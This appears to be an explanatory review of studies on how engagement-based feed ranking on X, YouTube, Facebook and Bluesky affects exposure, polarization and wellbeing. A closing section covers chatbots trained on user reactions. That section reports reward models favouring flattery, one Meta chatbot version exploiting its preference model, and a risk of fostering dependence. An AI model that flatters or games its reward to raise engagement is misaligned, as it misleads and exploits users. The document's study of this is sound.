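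The re-ranking used fewer than 20 tweets for each person, and the engagement ranking had chosen about half of them. A real platform could search thousands of posts for a civil one from the other side, which many people might be glad to see. The echo chamber effect may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it.

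### Which accounts gained visibility

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to examine which accounts benefited from the ranking. They counted how many participants saw each account in each of the two feeds. Because most participants leaned left, the researchers matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar left-leaning participants.

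Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, gained the most by far. His tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Influencers and political provocateurs, such as the right-wing activist Jack Posobiec, also made large gains. The biggest losers included *The Onion*, the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and the BBC. The researchers collected fewer posts overall from the ranked feeds, which exaggerates the losses, so the gains are more informative.

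Right-leaning accounts gained visibility among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They appeared in Democrats' ranked feeds about twice as often as one would expect from the accounts those users followed. Before Musk bought Twitter, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds across about 2 million users. They also found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, but they found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups.

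Efstratiou and colleagues used a regression on 2,667 accounts to estimate how closely each trait was associated with a gain in visibility when the other traits stayed the same. They measured provocation by asking a language model whether each tweet was "stirring up conflict". Accounts with more of these tweets gained visibility, while accounts that posted more about politics lost it, even though the tweets that stirred up conflict were often political. As in Milli and colleagues' results, the ranking seems to have favoured conflict more than politics as a subject.

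The strongest association was with Musk's attention. Accounts he had replied to or retweeted gained an average of 1.5 more viewers among the 376 participants than similar accounts he had not interacted with in these ways. Accounts that posted many links tended to lose viewers, which would hurt news organisations in particular. Efstratiou and colleagues suggest this was because Twitter was trying to keep people on the site.

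After the regression controlled for these traits, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral ones. Conflict appeared in 30% of right-leaning accounts' tweets, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones, and Musk had interacted with about twice as many right-leaning accounts as would be expected by chance. But left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones, so conflict and Musk's attention did not explain the whole gap between left and right. Whatever the reason, a person using the ranked feed would have seen more right-leaning accounts.

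The labels for conflict are rough. One researcher checked them against 200 tweets, and they scored 0.7 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The analysis also can't establish cause, since Musk might have replied to accounts because the ranking had already made them prominent.

Musk's lead also makes it harder to attribute everything in the feed to the engagement objective. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which he denied. A comparison of feeds measures the whole system, including any such code, so if the report was right, part of what researchers measured had nothing to do with predicted engagement.

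### Amplified values and users' own values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X's ranking reflects what users care about. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. A browser extension collected posts from both the ranked "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows.

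Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model trained on people's judgements identified which of these values each post expressed. For posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated how strongly each value was associated with promotion into the For You feed. The association was strongest for posts about obeying rules, keeping society secure and respecting tradition. Posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature were less likely to be promoted.

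To compare these results with people's own values, the researchers used the Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With no ties, the formula is

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of values, here 19. The average results were:

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
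|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking then favoured posts that did not. Across all participants, the correlation for amplified values was weak, at −0.15. In two unrelated lists of 19 values, a value's position typically differs by about 7.7 places. The typical difference is 8.3 places at a correlation of −0.15, and 6.5 places at 0.30, the correlation for followed accounts.

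The mismatch was clearest for Democrats. In a second study that Epstein and colleagues ran to check the findings, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The ranking is therefore better described as close to neutral for Republicans than as working against them. Democrats also perceived a weaker match between the feed and their values than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated the match.

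A negative correlation can arise even if X had not worked out what each person disliked and shown them more of it. The researchers pooled many users' posts to estimate amplification. If the ranking favoured posts about tradition and order for everyone, the correlation would be negative for anyone who gave those values low priority, as Democrats may do more often. The large gains of right-leaning accounts in Democrats' feeds in 2023 are also consistent with this explanation.

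The study is also only indirect evidence about provocation. A post praising obedience to the law may clash with a reader's values without being angry or hostile, and a furious post can express values the reader shares. The researchers also measured amplification only among posts from followed accounts. This left out strangers' posts, which may supply much of the provocation in a For You feed.

### Replies as a possible cause

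Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they were less selective in what they replied to, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that clashed with their values. A Democrat might object to an infuriating post in a reply, and X would then show that person more posts like it.

Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they could still have been important. In 2023, Twitter weighted one reply as heavily as 27 likes. At that rate, if all the other interactions were likes, replies would contribute about twice as much to the score as likes. The real formula uses predicted probabilities, and X may have changed the weights by autumn 2024, so this is only a rough guide to how a rare action can dominate a score.

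The evidence about replies is limited. In the 24 hours after collecting the feeds, the researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the correlations for replies are based on only about 65 replies. The researchers say a larger study needs to test whether replies cause the mismatch. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) likewise said the exact reason for the difference between the parties was unclear.

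Some summaries overstate the result. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says the study found that disagreement draws more engagement than agreement, but the correlations for likes and reposts show the opposite. If Epstein and colleagues are right, the problem is that X gave too much weight to an uncommon kind of engagement, not that people mostly engage with what they dislike.

X's former head of product responded to this study by naming the reply predictor as the largest cause of ragebait, which supports the researchers' suspicion. A direct test would change the weight on replies for some randomly chosen users and keep everything else the same. X could easily run this test, but outsiders can only observe that replies, mismatched values and the ranking are correlated.

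### The dispute over YouTube

Early research on YouTube examined a stronger claim, that recommendations lead people step by step from ordinary videos to extremist ones, a path critics called a "rabbit hole". To test this, researchers wrote programs that open a video, follow a recommendation, and repeat this many times. An influential 2020 audit by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used recommendations to map possible routes from milder political channels to the alt-right, a far-right movement. Efstratiou and colleagues note that such audits multiplied because YouTube used to give outside programs access to the data they needed.

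By contrast, later studies of what people actually watched found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites, as Milli and colleagues recount. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published one of these studies in 2023, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. These findings suggest that YouTube mostly served extreme videos to people who already wanted them. Horta Ribeiro later led the simulation that showed how both kinds of result could be true.

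Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in 2024, using pairs of automated accounts. One account copied a real person's viewing, while the other followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real people had chosen, and the difference was greatest for those who watched the most partisan content.

The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that recommendations are the usual route to extremist videos, though recommendations can still matter even if they lead few people there. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to show fewer borderline videos, so later studies can't establish what it was recommending before then. YouTube has also stopped offering the access that made the early audits possible, which makes new ones harder.

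### Why the designs disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose 5% of a site's videos are partisan, but partisan videos make up 25% of one viewer's recommendations and would make up 40% of what that viewer chose without recommendations. The recommender shows this viewer partisan videos at five times the rate they occur on the site, but at a lower rate than the viewer would choose them. Someone who wants to know what the recommender favours might use the site-wide baseline, but finding out whether it changes what people watch requires a comparison with what they would choose on their own.

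A chronological feed falls somewhere between these two. It reflects whom people choose to follow, but not which of those accounts' posts they would choose to see. The platform may also have influenced whom they follow by recommending accounts. In 2024, Kayla Duskin and colleagues used automated accounts to test Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow. The accounts that used the suggestions ended up with more politically varied networks than those that ignored them, so follow recommendations do not always make people's feeds more one-sided.

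Browsing records have a related weakness. If someone watches an extreme video through a subscription, the view counts as coming from the subscription, even if a recommendation introduced that person to the channel a year earlier. Recommendations could therefore play a small part in most views but a larger part in first getting people interested. To find out, researchers would need to follow people from before they discovered the channel, and few recruits would ever find it.

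Researchers know an automated account's full history because they decide exactly what it watches. But, as Horta Ribeiro's simulation illustrated, a program that follows every recommendation shows only what YouTube would offer a viewer who did the same, which few people do. Data from real people's feeds and browsing show what the platform offers actual users, but they mix the effects of the ranking with those of the users' past behaviour.

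Averages can also hide effects on the few people who watch the most extremist content. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 volunteers watch no extremist videos, and the other ten watch 50 each. The average is half a video per person, which describes neither group. If recommendations account for 10% of those views, they look unimportant overall, but they might still have been decisive for one or two people. A study of this size would have too few heavy viewers to tell.

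The findings about Twitter and YouTube also concern different kinds of content. Milli and colleagues found more hostility near the top of ordinary people's feeds, where users did not have to seek it out. The YouTube dispute is mainly about extremist channels that most people never watch. A ranking can make the everyday political posts in people's feeds angrier without leading many people to extremism. User demand explains the audience of an extremist channel better than it explains the extra hostile tweets people see when they open the app.

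## Field experiments on what feed ranking does to people

In field experiments, researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users to test whether the posts a ranking selects affect the people who see them. Random assignment makes the users with changed and unchanged feeds similar at the start, so a later difference in their attitudes or behaviour probably comes from the feed.

Some experiments replace a platform's ranking with a chronological feed, which changes the whole mix of posts at once, including jokes, news and posts from strangers. Others keep the ranking but move or hide particular posts, which isolates the effect of hostile content but doesn't test the effect of optimising for engagement.

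### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Meta and outside academics ran several experiments together during the 2020 US election. One of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), randomly assigned consenting users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram.

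Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Their political attitudes and levels of polarization were still about the same as those of other participants.

Of two other experiments in the collaboration, one reduced posts from like-minded sources and the other reduced reshared posts. Neither changed people's political attitudes. In a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the results showed the limits of trying to reduce polarization by changing the news feed. The reshare result is notable because Facebook's own data scientists had found that reshared posts were unusually likely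 to be false or toxic.

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had changed its ranking during the study. After the election, the company introduced temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues found that these measures reduced the misinformation in people's feeds and that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for them.

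Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy sources account for 5% of posts in a chronological feed, 4% under Facebook's usual ranking and 2% under its emergency ranking. A study that covered only the emergency period would find that the chronological feed more than doubled people's exposure to these sources, although the increase compared with the usual ranking would be only a quarter.

The objection therefore weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It is less of a problem for the finding that attitudes didn't change, because even an unusually large difference in misinformation had no measurable effect on them. But the experiment can't show how Facebook's ordinary ranking would have affected people in the weeks after the election.

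### Turning the ranking on at X

Nearly everyone on Facebook had used a ranked feed for years, so the Meta experiment could test only what happens when a platform turns ranking off. On X, some people had already chosen the chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could also test what happens when a platform turns ranking on.

The researchers recruited 4,965 active American users of X through the polling company YouGov between July and September 2023, without the platform's involvement. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

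The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the same feed.

| Outcome | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
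| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. About 3,800 people took part in the comparison for turning ranking off and only about 1,200 in the one for turning it on, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects from turning it off. The smaller sample makes the estimates for turning ranking on less precise. For the Trump investigations, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

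### Why turning it off didn't reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect arose because the ranking changed whom people followed. Among people who had used the chronological feed, 8.0% of those who stayed on it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed. The new follows also changed the chronological feeds of people who switched. By the end of the experiment, those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who hadn't switched. If they had turned the ranking off again, they would have kept seeing those posts.

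People who had used the ranked feed for a long time had probably already followed the accounts they liked from it, and turning it off didn't lead them to unfollow those accounts. Participants' opinions fit this explanation. Among people new to the ranked feed, 40.9% had a negative view of Zelensky after seven weeks, compared with 41.0% of long-term users who kept it and 33.4% of people who stayed on the chronological feed. Opinions about the Trump investigations followed a similar pattern.

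The explanation is plausible but unproven. Only about 550 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. More people seem to have changed their opinions than followed a new conservative account, so the posts in the ranked feed probably also persuaded some people directly. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one than other people do. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control. A more direct test would be to turn ranking on for several weeks and then off again for the same people.

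If the explanation is right, it also helps explain Meta's results. A chronological Facebook feed still contains posts from every page and group that the ranking once led someone to join. The lack of change when ranking was turned off is therefore weak evidence that ranking had never influenced anyone, though it doesn't show that ranking had.

### A shift to the right is not a shift to the extremes

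Gauthier and colleagues measured which direction opinions moved, not how far they were from the political centre. A left-wing user who moves to the right may become more moderate. People gave higher priority to inflation, immigration and crime, which are ordinary concerns for voters. The changes seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, for whom a move to the right could be a move away from the centre. However, the sample was too small to compare such groups reliably.

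Turning the ranking on or off had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization. A combined index of the two changed by less than 0.01 standard deviations in either case. Milli and colleagues had found that tweets from the ranked feed gave readers a slightly worse opinion of the other side, but this experiment showed no sign of a lasting change.

The direction of the shift may also have had little to do with the engagement objective. X's ranking favoured conservative posts during the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking can change political opinions within weeks, but it gives little support to the claim that optimising for engagement makes people more extreme.

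### An engagement ranking on Bluesky

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the ranking themselves, which the social network Bluesky allows. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment there by William Brady and colleagues. Over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed or a feed with a ranking meant to reduce the influence of extreme users.

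The engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Because the researchers knew exactly what their ranking optimised for, this is stronger evidence about optimising for engagement than any comparison of feeds on X.

Participants with the engagement ranking also thought that the people in their network were more hostile to the other party. This was a change in how they saw others, not in their own dislike of the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, which the researchers hadn't expected. Users who wrongly believe that others tolerate abuse may become more willing to post it. However, how participants posted, liked and shared did not change significantly over the eight weeks.

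Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically mixed platform. The size of the increase also depends on how the researchers built their ranking, and X or Facebook may combine engagement signals differently.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of hostile political posts. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users of X in July and August 2024, all Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's ranked feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least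 four.

For the first three days, the extension didn't change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds didn't change. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the researchers didn't remove any posts, partly because of possible concerns about censorship. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

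Piccardi and colleagues asked people about their feelings through short surveys in the feed and a longer survey the day after the experiment. All answers in this table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
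| Anger, while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using X | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The change in warmth lasted until the final survey, unlike the changes in anger and sadness, and was about as large as the average change in American attitudes over three years. The researchers didn't survey participants again, so it is unknown how long the change lasted after that.

The two treatments also had effects of similar size, even though one changed exposure to hostile posts much more. Pushing posts down reduced exposure by 91%, while adding posts raised it by only 23%. If the effect were proportional to exposure, the reduction should have changed people's feelings about four times as much as the increase did. Perhaps a few extra posts have a large effect when they appear in prominent positions. The estimates are also imprecise, and the plausible ranges for both effects on warmth after the experiment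 almost include zero.

Even so, the changes went in opposite directions, as one would expect if hostile posts make people colder towards the other party. Combined with the evidence that X's ranking amplified such posts, this supports a link from engagement ranking to affective polarization. But neither finding tests the whole link. Gauthier and colleagues did test it, by turning on X's ranking, and found no effect on affective polarization.

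### Hiding toxic posts

Optimising for engagement would favour provocative posts only if they make people use a platform more. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that even posts people find unpleasant could do this, because negative events and emotions have an unusually strong influence on behaviour.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the idea with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in the summer of 2022. Their browser extension recorded all participants' activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. It counted a text as toxic if software predicted that at least three in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

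The extension hid 7% of the posts and comments that these users would otherwise have seen in their browsers, and reduced the average toxicity of the text they saw by 73%. As a result:

- An index of engagement, including time spent, posts read, reactions and advertisements seen, fell by 0.054 standard deviations.
- Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%.
- The number of advertisements that people saw fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter.
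- People spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit.

Toxicity therefore seems to raise engagement, though the effect on the overall index was small. The last result also gives platforms a reason not to act alone, because some of the attention they lose goes to competitors. If every platform hid toxic posts, people would have fewer places to find them, and each company might lose less attention.

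People may have spent less time simply because there was less to read, and the experiment had no group from which the extension hid an equal number of harmless posts. To address this, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, even though they earned nothing extra for doing so. In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues attribute this to curiosity.

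The researchers also asked people how much they would need to be paid to read more posts like the ones they had seen. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Swearing without hate made no such difference, and people found posts with swearing more entertaining than milder versions. Some toxic posts may therefore hold people's attention against their interests, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, while others may hold it because people enjoy reading them.

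### Engagement and mental health

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression. The researchers' extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks from some of 664 desktop users, either during the 2024 election campaign or outside it. Hiding the posts raised symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if toxic posts held people's attention while making them worse off.

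This time, the researchers included a group from which they hid an equal share of random posts. That group's mental health didn't change, so having less to read did not cause the effect. People who had toxic posts hidden felt lonelier, especially those whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people than from celebrities or organisations. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side, and hiding a friend's angry post also hides what that friend cares about.

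The result comes from a single working paper based on questionnaires, and other researchers have yet to repeat it. It also concerns hiding posts completely, which is a stronger measure than ranking them lower. It still seriously challenges the assumption that removing provocation must benefit the people who see it. Provocative posts can also harm their targets, and the paper cites evidence that reducing hateful content can reduce hate crimes.

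### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments by Piccardi and Gauthier seem to conflict because both studied X but only Piccardi's found an effect on affective polarization. The difference between their treatments is a better explanation than Gauthier and colleagues' suggestion that such feelings are slow to change, since Piccardi's participants changed theirs within about a week. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the number and position of hostile posts, while turning on X's ranking in Gauthier's experiment also gave people about 20% more posts from entertainment accounts and far fewer from news organisations. These changes may have offset the effect of the additional hostility.

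The timing and the choice of participants may also have mattered. Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment during a presidential campaign and excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs more than a year before the election and included anyone who used X at least several times a month.

The findings on engagement also differ. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they visited, liked or reshared. People who saw fewer hostile posts averaged 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. A week-long study of this size could easily miss a fall of about 3%, and even in the toxicity experiment, people saw only 6% fewer advertisements on Twitter. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts. A feed that replaced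 hostile posts with milder political ones might therefore lose little engagement, much as Facebook lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions.

### The case for and against chronological feeds

A chronological feed reduced outrage on Bluesky and uncivil content on Facebook. It also removes some of the reward for provocation, because angry responses don't move a post up the feed. For someone who wants to see less hostility, it is a simple remedy that several platforms already offer.

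A chronological feed is less reliable as a remedy for other problems. It contained less political content than the ranked feed on Bluesky and X, but more on Facebook and Instagram, most likely because Meta's ranking was already limiting politics relative to what people's friends and pages posted. Removing a ranking also removes any safeguards the company has built into it, which is a particular concern during an emergency such as a disputed election.

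There is also little evidence that switching to a chronological feed changes people's attitudes. It did not do so on Facebook, on Instagram or among long-term users of X's ranked feed. A chronological feed might have more effect on new users, who have not yet followed accounts that a ranking showed them, but none of these experiments tested its effect on new users.

The drop in time spent on Facebook and Instagram is a cost to the company, but not necessarily to users.

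### Effects that short experiments miss

All of these experiments lasted from ten days to about three months, and each changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of a platform's users. They therefore do not measure changes in what authors write, because those posts reach both groups. One such change is the negative turn that a Polish party blamed on Facebook's ranking. The comparisons of feeds have the same limitation.

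Effects could also spread between users. In the first toxicity experiment, showing people fewer toxic posts reduced the average toxicity of their own posts and comments by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The Twitter drop was about a third of the reduction in the toxicity they saw. If the same ratio applied to everyone, a change that directly reduced toxicity in all feeds by 10% would make users' own posts about 3.4% less toxic. Other people would then see less toxicity and respond in turn, eventually bringing the total reduction to about 15%, but an experiment on scattered individuals would not capture these later rounds.

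This calculation assumes that small changes have proportional effects and that people see mostly posts by users like themselves. The Bluesky experiment is another reason for caution, since a feed with more outrage did not significantly change what people posted.

Ranking may have slow effects, but that possibility is not evidence that it does. On X, seven weeks were enough to bring new users' opinions close to those of long-term users, so at least some effects of ranking appear quickly. Effects across a whole platform could also be smaller than those in an experiment. If every feed were chronological, people seeking attention might post more often instead of more provocatively. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that calling social media a primary cause of polarization goes beyond the research.

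The experiments make it unlikely that changing one person's feed for a few months has a large effect on affective polarization, but they can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed for years. A company could investigate this by changing its ranking for whole regions or groups of friends, and comparing what they believe and post with what people under the old ranking believe and post.

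## Experiments that train chatbots on user reactions

The GPT-4o update suggested that training a chatbot on people's reactions favours flattery. Researchers can test this more directly with experiments and look for other effects, such as manipulation or hostility.

Two companies have published tests on their own users, which mostly measured whether people chatted more. Academic researchers have instead trained models on simulated users, which lets them look for harmful replies without exposing anyone to them. As a result, little of the evidence about harm comes from real users.

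### Choosing replies that prolong conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to make these characters more engaging. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, a reward model scored them, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. This method left the underlying chatbot unchanged.

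The company trained the reward model on up to 24 million examples of users' behaviour. It tried three signals: whether the user kept chatting after a reply, whether they pressed a button to get a different one, and how many stars they gave it.

Using a reward model to choose among a chatbot's candidate replies can change its behaviour considerably. Suppose that one in ten of its replies is flattering and that the reward model always scores flattery highest. With four candidates, the chance that at least one is flattering is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, so users would see more than three times as much flattery. With 16 candidates, the chance would be 81%. But this method can't produce a kind of reply that the chatbot never writes, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually make rare replies common.

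Irvine and colleagues report in their abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%. But the largest increase in length in their detailed results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The paper also contains unfilled placeholders, such as "a further X% improvement", so its exact figures deserve some caution.

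The most informative test followed new users for 30 days. It compared three reward models with a version of the app that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding the chatbot only for keeping people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest rise in retention. This fits Microsoft's reasoning about XiaoIce that some tricks prolong a conversation without giving people a reason to return. A company that measured only conversation length would have chosen the worst of the three models for its long-term interests.

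Some of the gains may have a harmless explanation. A reward model trained to predict the top rating of four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while one trained to predict at least two stars increased it by about 9%. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones. People may therefore have stayed partly because the chatbot wrote less nonsense. However, the researchers did not measure what kinds of reply the reward model favoured or whether users were better off, so the results can't rule out flattery or emotional dependence.

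### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta used engagement much more extensively to train the AI characters that people can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Meta developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025.

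The main training signal came from trained raters, who saw two replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta used their choices to train a preference model, a reward model that gives each reply a score such that

probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. Other models predicted the reactions of ordinary users, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

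To train each version, Meta generated many replies to real users' messages, kept those with high scores, and trained the chatbot to imitate them. Later, it had the chatbot write new replies and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the preference model gave them.

Meta used predictions of users' reactions only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate, not as rewards in reinforcement learning, because it had found several biases in them. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured flattery, a problem Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy. It also favoured long answers over useful clarifying questions, since people often rated the answer but not the question that made it possible.

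Before fully adopting a new version, Meta compared it with the existing one in a week-long A/B test, measuring the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly people engaged during the week, averaged over all users in the test. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who engaged at all.

The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. A win rate is how often the preference model scored the new version's reply higher than the previous version's reply to the same message, so 50% is a tie. Meta calculated it separately for messages from the public and from its own testers.

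| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, testers | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

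Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. The researchers write that seven did, but version 8 slightly lowered breadth. Some changes were also too small to distinguish from chance. But the largest gains are clear, and they are good evidence that a company can repeatedly train a chatbot to be more engaging.

Some of the gains came from pictures rather than from what the characters wrote. Version 9 let people ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main reason for its further gain.

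### Version 12 as a measured Goodhart failure

Version 12 is a rare example of Goodhart's law with published measurements. It had the highest win rate on public messages, but people who used it engaged less deeply than people who used version 11, though the breadth of their engagement hardly changed. The plausible range for the fall in depth was 0.2% to 5.6%, so it was probably real but may have been small.

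Nie and colleagues think reinforcement learning pushed the chatbot towards replies that the preference model could not judge reliably. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the usual link between score and engagement did not hold for unusual replies.

Meta then set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal. It treated a higher rate as a warning that the chatbot had learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to the ceiling, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on public messages and produced the largest rise in breadth. Version 11 had also been above 65% and increased depth by 18.2%. Three versions exceeded 65% in all, and these two were among the most successful.

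A gap between a version's win rates on testers' messages and on public ones is a more convincing warning sign. Version 12's win rate was 27 points lower on testers' messages, which suggests it had adapted too closely to the public messages used in training. The gap was 11 points for version 14 and less than 6 for every other version in the table. Nie and colleagues also recommend watching for such gaps. But with only one clear failure, it is hard to know how large a gap is dangerous.

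These precautions protect engagement rather than users. Version 12 failed because the score no longer predicted engagement. If it had raised engagement by making lonely people dependent on it, that would have counted as a success in Meta's A/B test.

### Changes in the characters' tone

Meta also used automated checks and other language models to track the style of the replies. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. The share with a preachy tone fell from 27% in version 3 to 19% in version 6. A related measure, the share of replies free of preaching, rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11.

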